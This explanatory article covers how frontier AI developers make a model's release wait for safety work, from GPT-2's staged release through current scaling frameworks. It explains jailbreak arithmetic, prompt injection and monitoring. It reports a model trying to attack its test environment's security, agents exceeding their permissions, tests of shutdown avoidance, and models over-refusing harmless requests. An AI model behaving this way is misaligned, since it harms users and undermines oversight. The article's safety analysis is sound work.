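# Safety work as a condition for releasing frontier language models

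## What does it mean to make a model's release wait for safety work?

A release gate is a condition that a developer must meet before releasing an AI model, and someone has the power to block the release if the condition isn't met. For large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the condition usually concerns safety. The developer has to show that protections against abuse are running and that staff can respond when those protections fail.

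OpenAI made an early decision of this kind in 2019, when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model from the public for fear of malicious uses. In 2026, AP (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI was slowing the rollout of a new model to add stronger protections, after tests revealed worrying autonomous behaviour. A day later, Google said it would for now limit its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a selected group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

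Before releasing a model, developers used to ask mainly whether it was safe. They now also ask whether everything around the model is ready, which requires different evidence.

### Frontier models and the products built on them

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Developers build one in stages, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these in detail. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. In post-training, the developer rewards the answers it wants and penalises those it doesn't, which is largely how a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds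 of millions of dollars.

"Frontier" models are the most capable current models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so which models count changes as the technology advances. The definition also includes agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and so can cause harm through their actions as well as their writing.

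Most people use models only as part of a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is part of the system, so testing the model alone does not test the filter.

### Hosted access and published weights

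With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website, an app or an API (which lets other software send requests) and get back only the results. With published weights, the developer posts the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

Hosting a model lets its developer keep control of it after launch. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives this as a reason for offering the company's most capable models only through its own services, where it can monitor for misuse, act on it, and adjust its protections to the abuse people actually attempt. A host can also limit what a given customer may do, or turn the model off. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took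 two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A site that hosts the files can delete them, which stops casual users, but copies on other people's machines remain. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. But publication also lets researchers study the model, small organisations adapt it to neglected languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

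Safety work before release matters much more when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't reverse that decision and can count only on the protections inside the model, which users may remove. A sensible test therefore includes such tampering. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become. Theft of a hosted model's weights would put the developer in a similar position, so the release conditions should also cover server security.

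### The stages of access

Between "finished training" and "anyone can sign up" there are usually several steps.

Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, comes first. Outsiders tend to overlook this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called it a key source of both benefits and risks, and found that governance of it appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described outside oversight as limited, although companies were increasingly using highly capable models to automate their own AI research. A developer can make internal deployment wait for safety work too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's behaviour that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff in general could use the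 model as a coding agent.

The developer next gives the model to selected testers, who probe it or try it on specialised work. A limited preview lets chosen customers use it for real tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began this way in June 2026, open only to customers the US government had approved. General release, the last step, makes the model available to anyone who signs up, sometimes for a fee.

A single model can be at several of these stages at once. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. A model can also move back to a more limited stage. When Mythos 5 returned after its suspension, it went first to a small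 group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

### Three questions that people run together

"Is it safe to release?" can mean any of the following:

- Is the model robust? That is, does the model itself behave safely across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack?
- Is the system robust? Do the model, the filters, the monitoring and the staff together keep harm low?
- Is the residual risk acceptable? Given what could still go wrong with every protection in place, do the benefits justify going ahead?

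Evidence about the model comes mostly from red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to make a model or its protections fail. A common attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Percentages like these are easy to misread, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. By the formula above, a model that resists about 93% of individual attempts would still be broken about half the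 time over ten attempts.

OpenAI states that its jailbreak tests of Astra's main model cover only one layer of protection. The product has others, including safety classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that flag harmful requests, answers or actions. In this approach, called defence in depth, developers stack protections so that all of them would have to fail before harm occurs, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains.

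Some researchers go further and doubt that the model is the right place to look for safety at all. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link. The text of such an email is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails, which would be an absurd degree of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. They conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They add that a host who reviews an account's whole history has far more information than a model can get from one request.

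*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of it, since they want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. But their point about context still holds. A request to find the flaw in a web browser can look the same whether it comes from a defender or an intruder, and OpenAI now sets a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it judges to be higher risk.

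The disagreement partly reflects two traditions. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Work on frontier AI typically looks at dangers that do not depend on any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. The engineers' method is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because it has no fixed context of use.

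Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement that no test result can settle. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept and in return for what. Developers publish the inputs to that decision in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI wrote that, under its own framework, Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

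### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and has two candidate models for it. The danger is that somebody will get the assistant to write a working attack on other people's computers.

One in twenty jailbreak attempts on Model A succeeds. Without other safeguards, an attacker would have a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and would almost certainly succeed within a hundred. But the company also runs a classifier that checks every answer before the user sees it and blocks nine in ten of the harmful ones, so only one attempt in two hundred gets through. Repeated attempts trigger an alert, and staff close the account by the tenth. The attacker therefore has about a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer before losing access.

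One attack in a thousand succeeds against Model B, which is a very good test result. The company therefore skips the classifier, sets no limit on requests and has nobody on duty at weekends. An attacker writes a script that makes five thousand attempts between Friday night and Monday morning. The chance that at least one works is over 99%, and if one does, the company finds out only when the victim reports it.

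The system with the more fallible model is closer to ready, though the arithmetic makes it look safer than it is. A phrasing that fools the model may fool the classifier too, and an attacker with twenty fresh accounts would get through more often than not, so the company also needs some check on who signs up. Whether even 5% is tolerable depends on the attack. The company could reasonably launch if the worst result is a crude script that ordinary security software stops, but it should not if the worst result is a way into hospital networks through a previously unknown flaw.

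### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a malicious person causes by using the model. Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what its users or developer intended, with no malicious user involved. For example, an agent might delete files it had no permission to touch because that was the quickest way to finish a job.

OpenAI treated misuse and misalignment as separate pathways to harm when it prepared Astra, and gave each its own protections. Against misuse, it relied on trained refusals, classifiers that look for abuse, and action against offending accounts. Against misalignment, it trained the model to stay within its authorised scope and added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. Vetting customers does not protect against misalignment, because even a trustworthy customer can start an agent that exceeds its authorised scope. The danger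 from misalignment also begins before release, as soon as the developer's own staff give the model tools, so a safety requirement that applies only at general release comes too late.

OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Nobody had asked either model to attack the infrastructure, so a filter for malicious requests would have had nothing to block.

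Some attacks belong to both categories. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may follow them against its user's wishes. The attacker is not the customer, and the developer needs protections of both kinds. Other harms fit neither category. A release condition on one model can do little about lost jobs or other slow changes caused by the widespread use of AI.

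### Two standing objections

One objection to any gate is that it delays benefits. While a model waits, nobody outside the company can use it for medicine or research, and defenders cannot use it to find security flaws before criminals do. Safeguards can also get in the way after launch. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Holding a model back may also delay what its developer learns about safety. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. This objection is weaker the more a company can learn from a few hundred chosen users, but those users are unlikely to include the people whose misuse it fears most.

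The other objection is that a gate can become a formality. The company that wants to sell the model generally also designs the tests and decides what counts as passing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer is better off not trying its hardest to turn its model into a hacking tool, because if it succeeds, it will have to release the model knowing what it can do. Outsiders have little power to correct this. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even a developer that runs its gate in good faith may therefore release a model that it should have held back.

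## How did safety work become a condition of release between 2019 and 2023?

In 2019 OpenAI was deciding whether to publish a model at all. By early 2023 it was asking whether a model's trained refusals, and the abuse detection and enforcement around it, were good enough for general use. The question changed in steps, largely because OpenAI learned something it had not foreseen each time it widened access.

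### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On familiar subjects it could write several coherent paragraphs, though OpenAI estimated that only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible abuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam, phishing and abusive posts. Fearing these abuses, OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

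In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as largely negative, with critics saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

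In May OpenAI named its policy "staged release" and published a version with 355 million parameters. A 774-million version followed in August and the full model in November. At each step the company considered how easily people could produce coherent text with that size of model, how soon others would build an equivalent, and how people were already using the smaller ones. Four research institutions studied the larger versions before their public release.

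*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored misuse during the nine months. Staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone writing code for it. The people in these discussions showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI conceded that it could not see what skilled, well-funded groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

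OpenAI's partners showed that people could abuse GPT-2 in roughly the way OpenAI feared. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained it on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its news stories on a ten-point scale. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI released the full model because its stories were only slightly more credible than those of the 774-million version, which was already public, and because it had not caught anyone abusing GPT-2 in this way.

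OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but at that accuracy most of its flags would be wrong on a website where few posts are machine-written. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector misjudged 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 495, so more than four in five flags would be false. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

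Meanwhile, delaying the release was becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work, because a motivated group could build its own copy. OpenAI still completed the staged release, partly to give other developers a full example of one.

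This process was only partly a release gate. OpenAI could decline to release the next version, and it said in August that abuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's finding, might change its plan. But it never said how much abuse would be enough. Most of the work also studied the model's social context, and little of it tried to make the model itself refuse requests.

Solaiman and colleagues found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for frameworks for doing so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of large general-purpose models, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

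### The argument over what GPT-2 had shown

In 2025 OpenAI gave a new account of its handling of GPT-2, writing that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It had thought the only way to practise for such a jump was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and therefore favoured iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system, watches how people use it and improves the next one.

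Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the GPT-2 release and accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that no part of the decision had rested on a belief in sudden AGI, and that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each one. He was most worried by the burden of proof he saw in the company's new account, under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act" on a concern.

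Brundage is defending his own work here, but the documents from 2019 support his account of the motive. They discuss spam, fake news and impersonation, and do not cite a coming jump to AGI as a reason for caution. OpenAI had given a similar account a year earlier in a submission to a US government agency. OpenAI (2024) described GPT-2 as an experiment in staged release that gave it the confidence to publish the full weights when it saw no significant misuse.

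Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that iterative deployment is meant to test such fears while the developer can still turn the model off. That is a good argument for hosted access, but it doesn't quite fit GPT-2, because OpenAI published the weights of every size it released and could only withhold the next one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a different problem, telling Nolan that learning from one release works best when the next system differs only slightly, and that OpenAI's next system may differ more than that.

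### GPT-3 and the move to hosted access

OpenAI changed its release method for GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API that let developers build GPT-3 into their own products, but it did not publish the weights. Access began as a private beta for selected customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the beta as free for two months.

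OpenAI (2020) said it used a private beta because it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. It wanted time to build tools for controlling the model's output and to study problems such as bias. It offered an API instead of publishing the weights because sales would help pay for its research, smaller companies could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and it could cut off access in response to misuse. Safety was one of several reasons for the API, which was also OpenAI's first commercial product.

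By late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access to GPT-3. Developers who got access also needed approval before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI said that month that reviewers asked who the users would be, how risky and how open-ended the application was, and what the developer would do about misuse. An application that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt looked dangerous. A developer could make it safer by limiting the length of inputs and outputs, keeping it to one topic, filtering its outputs or having a person check them.

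With GPT-3, OpenAI made thousands of small decisions about using the model in particular settings, and it could reverse any of them, whereas it had made one decision for everybody about GPT-2's weights.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list, so that developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to progress with its safeguards, citing a free content filter for developers, models that followed instructions better, monitoring for misuse, and its continuing review of applications before they went live. OpenAI also used its policies to restrict uses that the filter could not handle. It prohibited adult content, for example, because the system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. OpenAI said that it would allow more uses as the filters improved.

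The announcement gave no error rates for the filter, so outsiders could not check whether the safeguards were good enough. VentureBeat pointed out that the improvements did not solve GPT-3's tendency to produce toxic text, and that researchers had already used the model to write extremist material and disinformation. OpenAI also had business reasons to open access. Developers were producing 4.5 billion words a day with GPT-3 by March 2021, and Microsoft had just launched its own service selling the model to companies. The safety work may well have been a real condition of opening, but it is impossible to tell from the public record whether OpenAI would have waited longer without it.

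### Models that follow instructions

The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to a question by writing three more questions. OpenAI trained its improved models, called InstructGPT, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people first write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

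Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the results in March 2022. They tested the models on API requests from customers whose requests had not been used in training, and asked human labellers which answers they preferred. The labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

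The toxicity results were more mixed. The researchers prompted the models with sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of web text used to test whether a model will continue them offensively. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

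OpenAI had begun this work as alignment research with no commercial aim, but customers turned out to want the result, so safety work no longer looked like an expense with no return. However, a model that follows instructions more reliably also follows harmful ones more reliably, so it still needed trained refusals and protections outside the model.

### What two years of access taught OpenAI

In March 2022 OpenAI reviewed what it had learned since opening the API and concluded, as its main lesson, that it had prepared for the wrong abuses. Its early rules and detection tools focused on political disinformation and, for its code-writing model Codex, on malicious software. The company had since stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the examples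 of spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

OpenAI originally capped the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer text, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the bigger danger.

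This is good evidence that a developer cannot design all its protections in advance. It is weaker evidence that disinformation was a minor problem, because OpenAI could count only the abuse it detected. A propagandist who asks for a few plausible posts a day is much harder to detect than a spammer who sends thousands of similar requests. The earlier monitoring of GPT-2 had the same limitation.

OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first regarded the model as an internal research project. It had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Academic tests were of limited help, since they often used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those that customers wrote. The company therefore built its own measures of toxicity, along with classifiers for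 erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the next version of these classifiers in August 2022. Harmful requests are a tiny share of normal traffic, so people who label a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The researchers instead used active learning. They repeatedly used the current classifier to select examples it rated as uncertain or likely to be harmful, had people label them, and retrained the classifier. OpenAI offered the resulting moderation tool free to developers using its API. The method needs real traffic to learn from, which makes it hard to finish safeguards before launch. A limited trial partly solves this problem if its users resemble the eventual public.

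By then other companies were converging on similar practices. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs issued a joint statement of principles, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft expressed support for it. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends publishing rules of use, building systems to enforce them, evaluating the model and documenting its weaknesses. It lists approving applications before they go live as one possible enforcement measure. It does not set a level of risk at which a company should refuse to release a model.

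### Opening DALL-E 2

OpenAI repeated the GPT-3 pattern much faster with DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It began in spring 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added up to 1,000 people a week, and then moved to a paid beta that brought in more than a million. It removed the waiting list in September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says that stronger filters against sexual and violent images and new ways to detect and respond to misuse made this possible, and that the company learned to build them from the earlier users.

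A plan to widen access slowly is worth little without good security. Stability AI planned to offer its image model, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted launch. Stability AI therefore lost the chance to learn or fix whatever it had hoped to before publication.

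### LaMDA, Claude and Galactica

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. In 2022 it let small groups try LaMDA through an app that limited them to a few set activities. That December, according to CNBC, Google executives told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people wrong answers.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up the development of more capable AI, a concern about competition more than about danger to Claude's users. It was willing to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

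On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific literature that could summarise research and draft articles. Users soon posted confident but nonsensical output from it, including references to papers that did not exist, and Meta took down the public demonstration after about three days. The model's weights, which Meta had also published, remained available. Galactica invented facts in ordinary use, without any jailbreak, and this was especially harmful because Meta was presenting it as a tool for science.

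### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November 2022. The chatbot also made things up, but OpenAI presented it as a conversational assistant with known faults, and the public was much more forgiving. The company called it a "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, but anyone in a supported country could sign up for free, so it was effectively a general release. OpenAI used its moderation tool to warn about or block some unsafe content, and told users to expect the tool to miss some of it and to flag some safe content.

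The companies that had waited released their own chatbots after the launch. In March 2023 Google opened Bard, built on a version of LaMDA, and Anthropic released Claude. Anthropic had held back because it feared speeding up a race, a reason that mostly no longer applied once OpenAI had done so. OpenAI later described reactions to the launch as a Rorschach test, in which observers saw either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on how they expected AI to progress. Mowshowitz thinks this misses the main effects, which he identifies as a surge of money and attention for AI and OpenAI's transformation into a product company. A content filter or an application review could not have prevented either of these harms.

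### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. At launch, OpenAI (2023) said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes this work in detail and gives another reason for the delay, the risk that a hurried launch would push competitors to lower their standards.

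OpenAI began by asking more than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. They compared the model with search engines on questions relevant to building weapons, and in some cases using it shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. One tester connected the model to chemistry tools and used it to find a purchasable substitute for a leukaemia drug. Someone could repeat the same procedure with a dangerous compound.

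OpenAI then trained the model to refuse more precisely. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, and checked whether GPT-4 refused them. This check mattered because the earlier version had refused many innocent requests.

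Outside the model, OpenAI trained new classifiers for its monitoring and employed reviewers to check that the classifiers were blocking the right things. It could warn, suspend or ban users who kept asking for forbidden content. The company also recommended such safeguards to other developers, because training alone had left the model "quite brittle".

On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed company policy on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are large improvements, but the 82% is a relative figure from a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI published examples of jailbreaks that still worked on the launch version, including one that used the developer's opening instructions to give the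 model an extremist persona. OpenAI had also designed and tested most of the protections in English.

The tests of what GPT-4 might do on its own had a more serious gap. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, which found them ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But the group could not retrain the model for these tasks, as a determined misuser might try to do, and it never had the final version. OpenAI launched that version without further experiments on it, though it acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need them and that the model had improved in ways relevant to the test, including better problem-solving.

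By this point OpenAI was preparing a whole system for release, and had spent six months working on refusals, monitoring and enforcement. It still had not published a standard that a model had to meet before release. The system card proposes that developers should need assurance of sufficient safety above a "safety critical threshold", but it does not define the threshold or specify who should decide that a model has crossed it. Developers began to put answers to these questions in writing later in 2023.

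## How do developers decide how much protection a model needs?

Anthropic published the first of these written standards, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Twelve companies had published such policies by the time METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

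All the policies base the protection a model needs on what it can do. If a model isn't capable of helping anyone build a biological weapon, a jailbreak won't change that. Once it is capable, the developer needs strong protections before release, and for the most dangerous abilities, it may need them before development is finished.

### From a feared harm to a required safeguard

In its treatment of biological weapons, for example, OpenAI starts by defining how severe a harm must be to justify special rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

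The developer then sets a capability threshold, which defines the ability that would make this harm more likely. A model crosses the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts only the help that goes beyond the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, every model might add a little help and none would ever cross the threshold.

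OpenAI then tests the model with questions that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to fix problems in laboratory work. It also checks whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. The company runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings available, to learn what an attacker would get after defeating the refusals. It starts with automated tests and chooses in advance a score on each that will count as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

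If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each, and measures how well each safeguard works. It used to rerun the ability tests on the protected model, but now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses a test question may still answer it after being jailbroken.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

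In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the right tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
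- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Either condition is enough for a Critical rating. A model would qualify if it were very good at finding flaws but couldn't plan a campaign, or if it could invent new strategies using known flaws.

For self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be progress equal to a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

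The required safeguards also differ by category. A model with high ability in biology needs protections against misuse and against theft of its weights. One with high ability in cybersecurity needs both, plus protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might get around OpenAI's own monitoring. One with high ability in self-improvement needs only the protections against theft.

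In every case the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that attackers cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It can combine these arguments if together they cover every known plausible route to the harm. But OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misalignment during internal use. It also objects that the safeguards sections don't specify how sure the company must be, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This complaint is fair, because readers can check whether OpenAI tested its safeguards but have no agreed standard for judging whether they passed.

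The April 2025 version still appears to be in force, although OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise it to cover training as well as deployment. In September, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said a framework for this was in progress.

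### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's original policy took the strictest approach. It paired levels of model ability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model needed them.

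Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the split by arguing that a company which pauses alone may leave the field to less careful rivals. The policy has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
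- It can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- People rely on it heavily in sensitive settings, and it has enough access and skill at subterfuge that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible.
- It can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI itself.

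A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the total would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

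For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, including classifiers and defences against theft. For new weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt safeguards that even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic therefore believes that a model that could help with new weapons needs more protection than it is willing to guarantee by itself.

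A model's skill at cyberattacks, which led OpenAI to its first Critical designation, does not by itself trigger any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic can still restrict hacking through its usage rules.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, weighing the remaining risks of its models against their benefits. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising this to publish the analysis. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risks.

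### Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked levels

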